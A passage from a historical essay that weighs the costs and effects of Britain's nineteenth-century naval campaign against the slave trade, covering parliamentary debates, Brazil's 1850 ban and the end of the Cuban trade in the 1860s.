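Estimates of the navy's effort at its peak mostly agree. Eltis, as quoted by Lester, put it at about 15 percent of warships in commission and nearly 10 percent of naval manpower. Gwee and Tan, as reported by Marginal Revolution, put it at over 14 percent of the fleet. Burroughs's peak of 36 ships and 4,000 men is consistent with both estimates. Combined with Eltis's percentages, it would imply a navy of about 240 ships and 40,000 men. That is an average of 167 men per ship, compared with 111 on slave patrol, a gap to be expected because the navy sent its smaller vessels. Hutt's claim that suppression took a quarter of the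 navy afloat is higher because he left mail packets and survey ships out of the total and counted every ship on the American stations as part of the effort.

The squadron had a tenth of the navy's men, which does not fit the claim that it took half of the naval budget. Each of its men would have had to cost nine times as much as a man serving elsewhere in the navy. Lester found the claim in publicity for the Portsmouth memorial, along with a claim that the squadron cost 2 percent of national income. He traces the 2 percent figure to a misreading of Kaufmann and Pape's total.

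The peak also lasted only about a decade. Kaufmann and Pape put the average strength off West Africa at about fifteen ships from 1835 to 1843 and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Britain cut the patrols when it needed ships elsewhere. Eltis found sharp drops in 1840, when the navy was assembling a force for the Opium War against China, and during the Crimean War of 1854–56. France briefly made a larger effort for its size. Under an 1845 agreement, it doubled its squadron to 28 ships, which took a fifth of its naval resources.

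### Deaths, and the cost of each person freed

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the suppression campaign, mostly from disease. Their count includes sailors in the West Africa Squadron and on the American stations, soldiers in garrisons at Sierra Leone and elsewhere, members of inland expeditions, and officials of the mixed court at Freetown. The memorial's supporters used a lower figure, 1,587, which covers only sailors.

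According to Lester, the Daily Mail then raised the number to 17,000 by adding men who died of disease. This is not credible, because it would mean an average of more than 280 deaths a year for sixty years. That is more than died in the yellow fever outbreak of 1829, which killed 202 of the squadron's 792 officers and men, according to Unseen Histories' *The Royal Navy's Campaign to Suppress the Slave Trade with Stephen Taylor*.

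If Britain spent £11 million and freed about 150,000 people, it paid roughly £70 per person freed and lost one British life for every thirty people freed. With Hutt's £25 million, the cost is at least £165 per person, and with Kaufmann and Pape's full 1.78 percent, it is about £2,500. The estimate therefore varies more than thirtyfold depending on what is counted as a cost.

Even the lowest figure is a poor measure of value for money. It counts forced apprentices as free and leaves out people who were spared because the navy deterred voyages. Eltis estimates that slavers would otherwise have shipped another 290,000 people, and adding them to those freed lowers the cost to about £24 a person. The price of buying captives' freedom is not a fair comparison either. A man cost about £20 on the African coast in 1850, but a government that bought people there would have been paying dealers to capture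 more.

### Quarrels with France and the United States

The best-documented diplomatic damage came from the dispute with France. In 1831 the two countries agreed that each one's warships could search the other's merchant ships. Kaufmann and Pape describe how the searches caused growing popular anger in France from 1841, until Britain had to agree in 1845 to suspend the arrangement. William Gladstone, a future prime minister, told the Commons in 1850 that under the replacement treaty each country had promised to keep 26 cruisers off Africa. France had since obtained permission to keep only twelve and police only its own subjects, while Britain was still bound to keep 26.

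Kaufmann and Pape also connect the search dispute to the Crimean War. They argue that it helped prevent Britain and France from repairing their alliance, which led Britain to seek an understanding with Russia in 1845. This, they say, made the Tsar too confident that Britain would not oppose him over the Ottoman Empire. The connection is much less certain, because Britain and France had already fallen out over Syria in 1840 and each later step had other causes. The dispute clearly soured relations for several years, but there is little reason to hold the campaign partly responsible for the war.

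There was a war scare with the United States in 1841, when Britain claimed a right to board ships flying the American flag and check whether they were entitled to fly it. Britain backed down. It backed down again in 1858, after the navy began searching for slavers in Cuban waters and the American reaction raised fears that the United States might seize Cuba. Both retreats are well established. Kaufmann and Pape also list Anglo-American disputes over Santo Domingo and Central America in the 1850s, but do not show that the slave trade caused these disputes.

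Britain kept these costs down by treating strong and weak countries differently. Anstey told the Commons that Lord Aberdeen had paid compensation in 1842 to a French merchant whose property a naval captain had illegally seized. He could find no similar payment to a Brazilian or Portuguese subject, and said that naval officers disliked having to make such distinctions. Anstey was arguing for withdrawal, but the record supports his claim of unequal treatment. The Acts of 1839 and 1845 targeted Portuguese and Brazilian ships, while Britain gave way when France or the United States objected strongly enough.

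### The attempt to withdraw the squadron

Hutt, the MP for Gateshead, chaired Commons committees on the slave trade in 1848 and 1849. The second committee opposed suppression by force in its report, which passed only on his casting vote. Inglis told the House that Hutt had also used his casting vote to defeat six rival resolutions. Hutt answered that two members of his original majority had left Parliament between the sessions. In March 1850 he moved that Britain negotiate its release from every treaty that obliged it to station warships off the African coast.

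Hutt argued that demand drove the trade and that the navy had little effect on it. By his figures, exports of captives from Africa had risen from about 30,000 in 1842 to 84,000 in 1847, although the squadron had grown. He attributed the low 1842 figure to a commercial depression and to officials in Cuba and Brazil who were then trying to stop imports. He also noted that the naval witnesses most hopeful about suppression, including Joseph Denman, had not served on the coast for seven or eight years. Witnesses with recent experience had mostly given up hope. James Bandinel, who had run the Foreign Office's slave-trade department for thirty years, thought the squadron had achieved nothing.

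Both sides cited the most important witness, Sir Charles Hotham, who had commanded the squadron until 1849. His evidence supported Hutt's view that patrols could not end the trade: he told the committee that his ships had neither stopped it nor permanently checked it, that it depended entirely on commercial demand, and that the existing system was "futile". But he also said that withdrawing the squadron without a substitute would injure the country's honour, bring in small speculators and make the crossing crueller. According to Gladstone, the substitute Hotham had in mind was a treaty allowing Brazil to import a limited number of slaves.

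Henry Labouchere, President of the Board of Trade, used slave prices to defend the squadron. A man cost about £20 on the African coast and £100 in Cuba, while a shipping firm had recently agreed to carry free labourers from Sierra Leone to the West Indies for just over £6 each. From these figures, Labouchere estimated that an open trade would cut the Cuban price to £26 10s and that planters would buy many more people. He credited the squadron with the whole difference between that price and £100, though some of it came from bribes and traders' profits.

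Gladstone, who supported Hutt's motion, pointed instead to Brazil, where the price of a slave fell from 700 to 800 milreis (the Brazilian currency) in 1844 to 400 to 450 in 1847, despite a stronger squadron. He quoted Foreign Office figures showing that the navy had captured between 4 and 13 percent of the trade in each year since 1840, and concluded that the patrols amounted to a tax of at most 10 or 15 percent. His arithmetic was sound, since traders who lose 4 to 13 percent of their captives must charge 4 to 15 percent more for the rest to make up the loss.

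Gladstone's most serious charge was that the squadron killed more people than it freed. He estimated that traders, by overcrowding their ships to avoid capture, had raised the death rate on the crossing by ten percentage points, or 8,000 to 9,000 more deaths a year, compared with 5,000 or 6,000 people freed. His estimate depended on a death rate that nobody knew. Bandinel put it at 24 percent and Hotham at about 5. The voyage database's average for West-Central Africa, the main source of captives by then, is 9.2 percent over the whole history of the trade, much closer to Hotham's figure. Gladstone was probably wrong about the totals, but he was right that ships had become more crowded. In the returns for 1847 and 1848 he found nearly four captives per ton of a ship's capacity, whereas slave traders had asked to carry at most two when Parliament first regulated the trade in the 1780s.

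He also objected in principle to a policy under which "the government of one nation shall correct the morals of another". He said such an effort might be justified for a time, but not indefinitely. He listed the measures that ministers had hoped, one after another, would end the trade: the Spanish treaty, the equipment clause, patrols south of the equator, and agreements with France and the United States. Britain had obtained them all, at least on paper, but the trade continued. He thought that for a reasonable chance of success Britain would need 80 to 100 ships, a right to search French and American vessels, and power to punish foreign crews, which he did not believe other governments would grant.

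Liberated Africans in Sierra Leone also petitioned Parliament to keep the squadron, or at least to question some of them before deciding. Inglis reminded the House of their petition, in which they said that their relatives still faced the danger from which British cruisers had rescued them.

The Commons rejected Hutt's motion by 232 votes to 154. The Spectator's *News of the Week*, which opposed the squadron, complained that the Prime Minister, Lord John Russell, had made it a vote of confidence. On the morning of the debate, he told about 160 Liberal MPs that he would resign if he lost. Charles Lushington, the MP for Westminster, wrote afterwards that he was "heartily in favour of the withdrawal" but had abstained because he feared that a new government would bring back duties on imported grain. According to The Spectator, he suspected that many others had been in the same position.

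### Conviction and coalition politics

Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's persistence mainly by domestic politics. The campaign's most determined supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. Many believed that God punished nations for their sins, and saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church that discriminated against them at home. These beliefs made the cost seem unimportant. Kaufmann and Pape argue that sympathy for distant strangers would not have been enough by itself, and that people accepted such a large sacrifice because they thought they were also reforming England.

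After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4 to 16 percent of the vote, so a government that offended the Dissenters risked losing power. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting bargain a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes on each other's causes. Here, the abolitionists would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so politicians had to accept their programme in return for electoral support and a better reputation.

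Habit and national pride also helped keep the campaign going. The Foreign Office had run a slave trade department since 1821, and some leaders thought that giving up after so long would damage Britain's prestige. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that acting alone may have strengthened the country's resolve. When several countries share a burden, each asks whether it is doing too much, but a country acting alone can treat the effort as a matter of national honour. Labouchere's speech, which argued that withdrawal would be a disgrace, fits this description well.

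Gwee and Tan studied the votes in Parliament and reached a different conclusion. According to Marginal Revolution, they found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the dominant factor in support for the patrols. Their finding and Kaufmann and Pape's account can both be true, because Gwee and Tan explain why some MPs voted for the patrols and others against them, while Kaufmann and Pape explain why governments of both parties kept proposing to pay for them. An MP could vote from conviction for a policy that ministers kept proposing because they needed Dissenters' votes. Lester goes too far in reading Kaufmann and Pape as saying that British anti-slavery was mostly self-interest, since they found that it brought Britain no noticeable material benefit.

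The 1850 vote is hard to use as evidence for either explanation. Russell's threat gave Liberals a reason to support the squadron whatever they thought of it, so not all votes for the patrols were based on principle. The recorded votes also leave out people like Lushington, who stayed away.

Some opponents of slavery also opposed the naval campaign. Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) describes a movement that split after 1833 but remained influential. By 1850 the Anti-Slavery Society had condemned suppression by force, and Gladstone, who called the slave trade the foulest crime in history, voted with Hutt. These divisions make it less likely that ministers kept the squadron simply to please organised abolitionists. They may have feared the wider public, which Labouchere said would call MPs to account for abandoning the cause, or may have believed in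 the policy themselves.

The majority against the motion was 78, so it would have passed if 40 MPs had changed sides. Russell had promised to resign if it did, and the vote came only three months before his government sent warships into Brazilian harbours.

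## Brazil in 1850: naval force and the closing of the largest market

In the first half of 1850 British warships began seizing slave ships inside Brazilian harbours. Brazil passed a new law against the slave trade that September, and by 1852 the trade had almost stopped. According to Botelho (2025), Brazil received 2.14 million of the 3.25 million Africans whom slavers landed between 1801 and 1856. Brazil is the strongest case for naval force closing a market, but its own government had also changed since its earlier ban, and historians disagree about how much the British seizures and the change in government each contributed.

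### Why the ban of 1831 failed

Under a treaty with Britain, Brazil's slave trade became illegal in March 1830. Merchants had three years' notice and hurried to bring in captives before the deadline. On 7 November 1831 Brazil added its own law, which declared that all captives landed from then on were free, fined importers and offered rewards to informers.

The table combines modern estimates for the years up to 1831, chiefly from SlaveVoyages, with later figures from Bethell's *Britain and Brazil (1808–1914)* (2018).

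| Year | Africans landed in Brazil | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 1825 | About 43,000 | Legal from south of the equator |
| 1830 | About 50,000 | Illegal by treaty from March |
| 1831 | About 6,000 | Illegal by Brazilian law from November |
| 1831–1850, yearly average | More than 37,500 | Illegal |
| 1848 | 60,000 | Illegal; the highest year |
| 1851 | 3,278 | Illegal under the new law of 1850 |
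| 1852 | Fewer than 1,000 | Illegal |
| 1855 | Last known attempt | Illegal |

The fall from 50,000 to 6,000 is probably overstated, because smugglers left fewer records than legal traders. Landings did drop, however, and stayed low through the first half of the 1830s. Brazilians still call a rule that nobody means to enforce *para inglês ver*, "for the English to see", and many historians, including Bethell, apply the phrase to the law of 1831. But Bethell adds that customs officers, police and judges at first made some effort to find and free people landed illegally. They largely gave up after a few years, so the phrase fits the late 1830s better than 1831.

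Planters wanted more workers as coffee growing spread and European demand for coffee, sugar and cotton rose. Meanwhile, the state was losing control of the provinces. The first emperor abdicated in 1831, leaving regents to govern for his young son. According to Macmillan's *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, an 1834 reform gave the provinces more power and set off violent competition for it. Merchants and planters took over local units of the National Guard, a new militia. Five major provincial revolts broke out between 1832 and 1838, and a war in the northern province of Pará may have killed a fifth of its people.

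The officials and jurors who had to enforce the law lived among the buyers of slaves. In 1836 the president (governor) of Bahia province told its assembly that the courts had punished no one for the illegal trade (Graden 2010, *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil*). Traders could bribe governors, police, judges, juries, customs staff and even foreign consuls.

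In 1837 the Marquis of Barbacena, a senior statesman, proposed to pursue slave ships harder but stop treating the purchase of smuggled captives as a crime. This would have given planters less reason to obstruct the law. But the proposal satisfied neither the deputies who sided with the planters nor the few who opposed slavery.

Slave traders illegally landed more than 750,000 people in Brazil between 1831 and 1850. By Bethell's figures, the Brazilian authorities freed 3,000 to 4,000 under the laws of 1831 and 1850 together, or about half of one percent of the number landed.

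### What British seizures changed before 1850

Slave imports fell again in the early 1840s. Botelho attributes this to repression under the British treaty, and Macmillan to the heavy losses British squadrons inflicted between mid-1839 and mid-1842. Hutt had blamed a commercial depression and local officials instead. All of these causes operated at the same time, so the fall does not show how much the patrols could achieve alone.

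Britain also struggled to keep up the pressure. After several incidents off Brazil, the British government ordered its officers in July 1844 to make no captures in Brazilian waters without the agreement of local authorities. The Aberdeen Act of 1845 then let British courts condemn Brazilian slave ships, and captures increased. The trade to Brazil still grew, and 1847 to 1849 were the busiest three years in its history. Traders shared their losses, bought insurance against capture, and sent out old, slow vessels as decoys.

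The Act may even have increased imports for a time. Graden argues that by the mid-1840s many people expected the British navy to cut off the supply of captives, which made buyers more eager to bring in as many as possible. If so, British seizures helped create the surplus of captives that made a ban easier for planters to accept in 1850.

British diplomats disagreed about how the seizures affected Brazilian politics. Lord Howden, the minister in Rio de Janeiro, saw little hope of progress with either party and told Palmerston that "all parties are alike in their hatred of us". In August 1848 his colleague James Hudson reported a "very satisfactory change" in government and public opinion. He credited the captures under the Aberdeen Act, alarm at the number of Africans arriving, and Brazil's growing isolation. But Hudson had an interest in reporting progress, and 1848 was the peak year for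 slave imports. At most, the seizures had begun to change politicians' views of the trade's future without reducing its size.

### Warships in Brazilian ports

Palmerston intensified the campaign off Brazil in 1849. Ships from a blockade of Buenos Aires had become available, and a well-placed informant in Brazil supplied regular intelligence on slavers. By June 1850 British warships were regularly entering Brazilian ports and sending parties ashore. The navy acted under the Aberdeen Act, but Bethell calls the operations a "blatant violation of Brazilian sovereignty".

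The most serious clash came at Paranaguá, in southern Brazil, where a coastal fort and a British warship exchanged fire. Rumours spread that Palmerston would blockade the whole coast or declare war. On 8 July most members of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, favoured strong resistance. Three days later the young emperor, Pedro II, chaired a meeting of his advisory Council of State, which came to the opposite conclusion.

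According to Macmillan, the council thought a long conflict with Britain would be disastrous. It would paralyse Brazil's commerce and cut public revenue, about half of which came from duties on trade. It might also encourage slave revolts and undo the recent recovery of order. Brazil also expected a war with Argentina and could not risk making Britain another enemy.

The foreign minister, Paulino Soares de Sousa, told the deputies that the traders, rather than the planters, made most of the money, and that the planters would have to adapt. He said the rest of the civilised world now opposed the trade, and asked, "can we resist the torrent?" No other country had offered Brazil any support.

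The new law, dated 4 September 1850, was named after the justice minister, Eusébio de Queirós. It again made landing captives a crime, but this time provincial presidents, police chiefs and local magistrates enforced it. They could act against landings on the beach and traders' businesses in the towns, which a British captain could do only by invading.

Some historians doubt that the trade ended so abruptly. Boccia and Malerbi (1977), in *O contrabando de escravos para São Paulo*, argue that Africans continued to enter the province of São Paulo in large, though reduced, numbers for some years after 1850. Illegal landings could have escaped the official count, but they cannot have come close to meeting demand, because slave prices rose steeply and planters in the coffee provinces began buying people from other parts of Brazil. *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)*, also by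 Bethell, puts this internal trade at 5,000 to 6,000 people a year for the next two decades, far fewer than had come from Africa.

### Why Brazil acted in 1850

Historians have proposed several reasons for Brazil's decision to end the slave trade in 1850. Some of the conditions they cite had existed earlier without ending the trade, so those conditions cannot explain the decision on their own.

| Explanation | Present earlier? | What it could explain |
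|---|---|---|
| British naval force | At sea, yes; on this scale in Brazilian ports, no | The timing of the law |
| A state able to enforce its laws | Not in 1831; still developing in 1845 | Why enforcement worked and lasted |
| Fear of slave revolt | Yes, especially after 1835 | Some of the support for a ban |
| Yellow fever | No comparable epidemic | Extra urgency at most |
| A glut of captives | Yes, around 1830 | Weak resistance from planters at first |
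| Planters' debts to traders | Growing by the 1840s | Planters' willingness to abandon the traders |

Bethell's 1970 book on the abolition of the Brazilian trade made the main case for the importance of British coercion. He concluded that naval action had at the least "greatly accelerated" Brazil's own efforts, even if it was not their only cause. The events of July 1850 support him. The state's strength and the price of slaves could not have changed much between 8 and 11 July, but ministers had just seen from the fighting at Paranaguá what continued defiance would involve.

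The threat worked because it endangered much more than the slave trade. Patrols off Africa captured some of the slave merchants' ships, but warships in Brazilian ports put at risk all the country's coastal trade and the customs revenue that funded its government. This gave ministers a reason to act against the slave merchants even if they cared nothing for the captives.

Brazil's ability to carry out its decision depended on the strength of its government as well as on British coercion. Needell (2001), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, agrees that British pressure was central but gives more weight to Brazilian politics and leadership. The Conservatives had returned to office in 1837 and brought local courts back under central control. By the end of the 1840s the government had defeated the provincial revolts, the last of them in Pernambuco in 1848–49. The Conservative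 ministry that took office in 1848 was the strongest since independence.

Britain had unintentionally helped to pay for this recovery. Its commercial treaty with Brazil had capped duties on British goods at 15 percent, but Brazil ended the treaty in 1844 and raised import duties to between 25 and 30 percent. According to Macmillan, the extra revenue helped Brazil build up its navy, which could then patrol against slavers.

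The Conservatives represented merchants and planters and had publicly defended slavery, but in Needell's view they "chose their state over their long-term access to slave labour". Needell argues that if the Liberals, who governed from 1844 to 1848, had still been in power, the same British attacks would probably have led to ineffective protests, political chaos and war. His claim cannot be tested, but it fits the record of the 1830s, when Liberals were more willing than Conservatives to suppress the trade but still failed.

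Macmillan combines the two arguments. In his account, naval force broke a political deadlock and pushed Brazil's leaders in a direction they were already moving. They wanted a modern state with close ties to Europe, and the slave trade had become an embarrassment. This explains why similar pressure had less effect in the 1830s, but it may overstate how clear the leaders' intentions were, since most deputies still wanted to resist in early July.

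The best evidence that Brazil acted on its own initiative is an internal memorandum in which Queirós authorised police action against traders. Bethell and Needell both conclude from it that the government had begun to close the trade before British pressure increased in January 1850. But Palmerston had already stepped up operations off Brazil in 1849, and the Aberdeen Act had been in force since 1845. So although the memorandum is good evidence that ministers were not simply waiting for orders, it only weakly supports the claim that they would have acted without British pressure.

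Politicians also had reasons to give different accounts. The Brazilian government stressed its own initiative, while its Liberal opponents and the British government stressed British pressure. In Britain, opponents of the naval campaign preferred the Brazilian government's version.

### Revolt, disease, surplus and debt

Graden argues that enslaved people's resistance helped force the decision. He begins with the Malê revolt of January 1835, when about 600 African slaves and freedmen, many of them Muslims, fought troops, police and armed civilians in Salvador for three hours. At least 70 rebels died. In 1848 police in the far south arrested 300 people over a planned rising, and ten died from floggings. The same year a committee in Rio de Janeiro province reported on a secret African society that was organised in groups of fifty and whose alleged plan included poisoning slave owners. In March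 1849 some 300 slaves rose in Espírito Santo and demanded letters of freedom.

Queirós himself supports this view. In 1852 he told the Chamber that signs of unrest in several districts had produced "a terror that I shall call salutary", and that planters who had once insisted on the trade were now the first to want it stopped.

Needell replies by asking, "How terrified of Africans could the slaveholders have been" if they bought them so eagerly? The Malê revolt had not interrupted the trade, and traders landed about a thousand people near Salvador within days of it. But slaveholders could have bought eagerly and still been afraid. A planter who stopped buying would have had fewer workers and been hardly any safer, because his neighbours would have gone on importing. Only a ban on everyone could reduce the danger, so many planters could have wanted one while still buying.

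Fear of revolt fits the timing less well than British force does. Queirós spoke two years after the decision, when a domestic explanation was less humiliating than admitting that Brazil had yielded to British force. Some of Graden's other evidence, such as arrests in Salvador and Recife in 1853, also comes too late to have influenced the law. In July 1850 the council did discuss the risk of revolt, but as a danger that conflict with Britain would make worse. Graden likewise finds that seeing British cruisers encouraged Africans in Brazil to resist. Fear of revolt therefore made the British threat more effective, so it is hard to treat the two as separate causes.

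The yellow fever epidemic, which some people blamed on slave ships, fits the timing better because it struck Brazilian ports in 1849–50. Needell reviewed this explanation too and was not convinced. The epidemic was already months old in July, so it cannot explain why the government changed course within three days.

The surplus of captives helps explain why planters put up so little resistance. Slave prices in Brazil had already fallen sharply by 1847, as Gladstone told Parliament, and record imports followed. A planter who had just bought captives could do without new ones for a while, and a ban would raise the value of those he owned. But planters had also bought heavily before the 1831 ban, and the trade recovered within a few years. The surplus may have helped the 1850 law pass, but it cannot explain why the trade did not recover afterward, when the surplus disappeared and rising prices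 made smuggling more tempting.

Debt may have weakened the alliance between planters and traders. Many planters had bought captives on long-term credit and owed money to merchants, many of them Portuguese. In 1850 the city council of Salvador complained that the trade was mainly in the hands of foreigners who were taking over the nation's commerce. Palmerston had argued that naval action could counter the traders' grip on Brazilian politics, and this kind of resentment was something he could exploit. But nobody has shown how much planters owed or how many politicians changed their minds because of the debt.

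British force best explains why Brazil acted against the slave trade in 1850, and the strength of the Brazilian state best explains why the ban worked. In 1831 the state was weak and Britain was not attacking Brazilian ports. In 1845 Britain claimed new powers over Brazilian ships but used them mainly at sea, while a Liberal government in Rio did little about the trade. In 1850, for the first time, Britain threatened all of Brazil's commerce while Brazil had a government able to enforce a ban.

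### Supply and demand in the Brazilian case

Studies that compare naval patrols with market closures treat Brazil's 1850 law as a demand-side change. Gwee and Tan, for example, credit the law with the main fall in the trade. The change was demand-side in the sense that the importing state enforced its own ban. But rising prices show that planters still wanted captives, and British naval force had helped to cause the enforcement. Both the navy and the Brazilian officials who made the ban work therefore deserve credit for the fall.

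The effect of the attacks depends on how much longer the trade would have lasted without them. At the average rate for 1831–1850, each additional year would have brought about 37,500 more people to Brazil. If Brazil would have ended the trade by the end of 1851 anyway, the attacks spared fewer than 50,000 people the crossing. If the trade would have lasted another eight years, they spared about 300,000, slightly more than Eltis's estimate for the whole British campaign. Nobody knows how long it would have continued, so any verdict on the whole campaign is highly uncertain.

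The threat may also have been weaker than it looked. Macmillan sees some bluff in Britain's position after Paranaguá, which had alarmed British naval officers. He thinks support in Britain might have collapsed if Brazil had held out. Hutt's motion to withdraw the African squadron had won 154 votes months before. But Brazilian ministers could not count on such a collapse, and waiting for it would have put their revenue at risk.

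Britain kept the threat of force in place after the trade had ended. In 1858 Palmerston defended the Aberdeen Act by arguing that Brazil would keep to its policy "so long as you have the act in reserve". Around New Year 1863 British ships briefly blockaded Rio de Janeiro in another dispute, although the government in London later disowned the action. Brazil's continued enforcement was therefore not purely voluntary. But because Brazilian officials were enforcing the ban, Britain no longer had to seize ships in Brazilian ports to maintain it.

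### What closure changed inside Brazil

The law did nothing for most of the people traders had already landed illegally. The British government held that everyone imported since 1830 was legally free, along with their children and grandchildren. Sérgio Teixeira de Macedo, Brazil's minister in London, answered that freeing them would release most slaves of working age and destroy the Brazilian empire. "In slavery they must remain", he said. A national register of slaves in 1872 settled the matter in the owners' favour, and slavery lasted until 1888.

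Closing the trade made slavery harder to sustain, because deaths among enslaved people in Brazil exceeded births and owners had relied on captives from Africa to replace them. Bethell writes that the slave population fell from between 2 and 2.5 million in the middle of the century to 1.5 million in 1872. Botelho estimates only 1.49 million for 1850, slightly below his corrected figure of 1.56 million for 1872. The slave population is unlikely to have grown without imports, so his figure for 1850 is probably too low or the decline was smaller than Bethell suggests.

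Free workers appear to have gained from the end of the slave trade. *African Slavery and the Reckoning of Brazil* (Lambais and Palma, 2025) uses about 17,000 records of wages and prices from Salvador and Rio de Janeiro from 1574 to 1920. Unskilled free workers competed with enslaved people for jobs such as carrying goods and working in the ports. When the supply from Africa stopped, enslaved people became more expensive, which gave employers reason to hire free workers instead.

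To estimate the effect of each ban, Lambais and Palma compared wages in the two cities with those in 22 places in Europe, Asia and Latin America. They gave more weight to places where wages had followed a similar path before the ban, and measured how far Brazilian wages diverged from this weighted average afterward. Wages rose by 28 percent more after the British and American bans of 1807, 46 percent more after the Brazilian law of 1831, and 42 percent more after the law of 1850. Repeating the test with false dates showed no significant effects, and allowing for differences in local prices hardly changed the results.

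The estimates are imprecise, partly because they rest on only two Brazilian cities. For 1850 the margin of error runs from about 10 to 74 percent. Oddly, wages rose as much after 1831, when the trade soon recovered, as after 1850, when it ended for good. The 1831 ban may at first have reduced the supply of workers more than its reputation suggests. Other changes in Brazil during the turbulent 1830s could also have raised wages, and the comparison with foreign cities would not remove their effect.

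Employers also changed their methods. In the 1850s, the port of Rio adopted steam cranes for loading that enslaved men had done by hand. In Salvador, where enslaved porters had carried people in chairs, a public lift later connected the lower and upper parts of the city. Lambais and Palma cite both as examples of a shift towards methods that made free workers more productive, though two cases cannot show how common the shift was.

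Lambais and Palma attribute the wage increases to the bans, which requires assuming that the timing of each ban was unrelated to other causes of wage changes in Brazil. They argue that this is plausible because the pressure came from Britain. The assumption is easiest to accept for 1807, when Brazil had no part in the decision. It is harder to accept for 1850, because the stronger state and higher customs revenue that made the law enforceable could also have affected wages.

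## Cuba, other importing countries and British demand for sugar

The Cuban slave trade lasted about fifteen years longer than the Brazilian one, although Spain had given Britain wider powers than Brazil ever did. In 1817 Spain agreed to ban the trade, and in 1835 it accepted the equipment clause. As in Brazil, the trade ended after a stronger country threatened something the government valued more than the trade. But in the 1860s Spain feared the United States most.

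### Why the Cuban trade survived the treaties

Spanish governments believed that Cuba, their richest colony, could not prosper without slavery. According to *Esclavitud, corrupción y poder en Cuba* (Zúñiga Crespo, 2023), these governments enforced the treaties when they needed British support and neglected them otherwise. Leading slave traders such as Julián Zulueta were powerful in Cuban politics and business, and officials tolerated what they did.

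Spanish law would have hampered even an honest official. The treaty of 1835 required Spain to pass a criminal law against slave trading, but Spain did not do so until 1845. That law protected planters' property and barred officials from intervening once newly landed captives had reached an estate. A smuggler therefore had to avoid the authorities only at sea and on the journey inland from the beach.

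Cuba's slave trade could shrink quickly when conditions changed. British officials listed 59 departures for Africa in 1839. *L'abolition de l'esclavage à Cuba* reports that only three slave ships left Havana in 1842 and nine arrived. The two counts may use different definitions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The slump probably had the same mixed causes as Brazil's slump in those years, and the trade later recovered.

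By the end of the 1850s the slave trade to Cuba was booming. British officials estimated that traders landed 79,332 people there from 1859 to 1861, the highest estimate for forty years, according to *The abolition of the Cuban slave trade* (2009). That is about 26,000 a year, on an island with some 370,000 enslaved people. Steam power had let sugar estates expand, so planters wanted more workers. Each steamship also carried far more captives than a sailing ship, and two steamships landed 3,000 people in 1859, about a tenth of the year's total. Many slavers sailed under the American flag, so British officers could not search them.

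Britain never attacked slave ships inside Cuban harbours as it had in Brazil. Kaufmann and Pape mention a war scare with Spain in 1853. But Britain had good reason to be careful, because weakening Spain's hold on Cuba might have helped the United States take the island.

### What changed in the 1860s

The American Civil War removed much of the trade's protection. In the late 1850s some white Southerners had wanted to reopen the slave trade to the United States, and Abraham Lincoln opposed this in his 1860 presidential campaign. The Confederacy, formed by the slave states that left the Union, banned the trade in its 1861 constitution. According to Harris, it did so because the question divided its supporters when they needed unity. Lincoln's government no longer had to satisfy the states that had left, and it wanted to keep Britain out of the war.

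On 7 April 1862 the United States accepted the right of search that it had refused for decades. The *Treaty between United States and Great Britain* let each navy search the other country's merchant ships within 200 miles of the African coast and within thirty leagues, or about 100 miles, of Cuba. The treaty's equipment clause listed ten kinds of suspicious items. If officers found any of these, the court would presume that the ship was a slaver unless its owner proved otherwise. The owner could not claim compensation even if the court released the ship.

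The treaty set up mixed courts at Sierra Leone, the Cape of Good Hope and New York. The New York court was the only such court ever to sit in the United States, according to editorial commentary in Schufeldt's *Secret History of the Slave Trade to Cuba* (1970). New York mattered because traders had been fitting out slave ships there and sending them to Africa by way of Havana, as Earl Russell, the Foreign Secretary, told the House of Lords in May 1862 (Hansard).

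American courts also became more dangerous for slave traders. Lincoln refused to commute the death sentence of Nathaniel Gordon, the only American executed under the law against slaving. According to *Blind Justice*, Lincoln reviewed 456 civil cases and issued 375 pardons, but he pardoned only one of the four slave traders whose cases reached him. Harris writes that the Portuguese merchants who had organised voyages from New York fled, and that the American slave trade had stopped by 1863.

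If the North won the Civil War, the United States might use abolition as a pretext to annex Cuba, and Zúñiga Crespo argues that this danger pushed Spain to show that it was serious about ending the trade. Domingo Dulce became captain-general, the island's governor and military commander, in December 1862. His predecessor had made no effort to reduce the trade, and Madrid had expected Dulce to continue his policies.

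Within two months Dulce ordered the arrest of two rich Havana merchants, Francisco Durañona and Antonio Tuero, on suspicion of slave trading. He shipped them to Spain without a trial or a written charge. They complained in a Madrid newspaper that he had already deported 28 other people. Dulce wanted to send such men far away because people exiled to a nearby island could easily return. In 1864 he agreed to let the two merchants come back if they gave up the trade. The Spanish government did not formally give him special powers to deport people until August 1865.

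Dulce did more than any other governor to end the trade, but he sometimes enforced the ban inconsistently. Shortly before he took office, an expedition financed by Zulueta had landed about 700 Africans near Cienfuegos. The political governor of Havana, Pedro de Navascués, warned Dulce that disease might spread among them. Dulce had Navascués legalise their enslavement by issuing papers that registered them as slaves. Dulce explained that the plantations needed workers and that the traders had promised to organise no more expeditions while he governed. He later deported Navascués after they quarrelled over the case.

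The United States also helped Dulce in the case of José Agustín Argüelles, a provincial governor accused in a dispute over captured Africans. Argüelles had gone to the United States, but the Americans refused him asylum and sent him back at Dulce's request. He went to prison in Havana in 1864.

Spain introduced a new law to repress and punish the slave trade in 1866–67. Pozuelo Mascaraque, in *Sociedad española y abolicionismo en la segunda mitad del siglo XIX*, dates the first effective action to the 1860s, though slavery lasted in Cuba until 1886.

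The treaty, the war and Dulce's arrests came within about a year of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. Britain had also annexed Lagos in 1861, which cut traders off from an important source of captives. The treaty strengthened the patrols by closing the gap that slavers had exploited for more than twenty years. But ships were still reaching Cuba in the mid-1860s, so the treaty did not end the trade by itself. British diplomats had pressed Spain for decades with little success, and Spain acted when the United States added its power to British pressure.

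### Countries that made their own decisions

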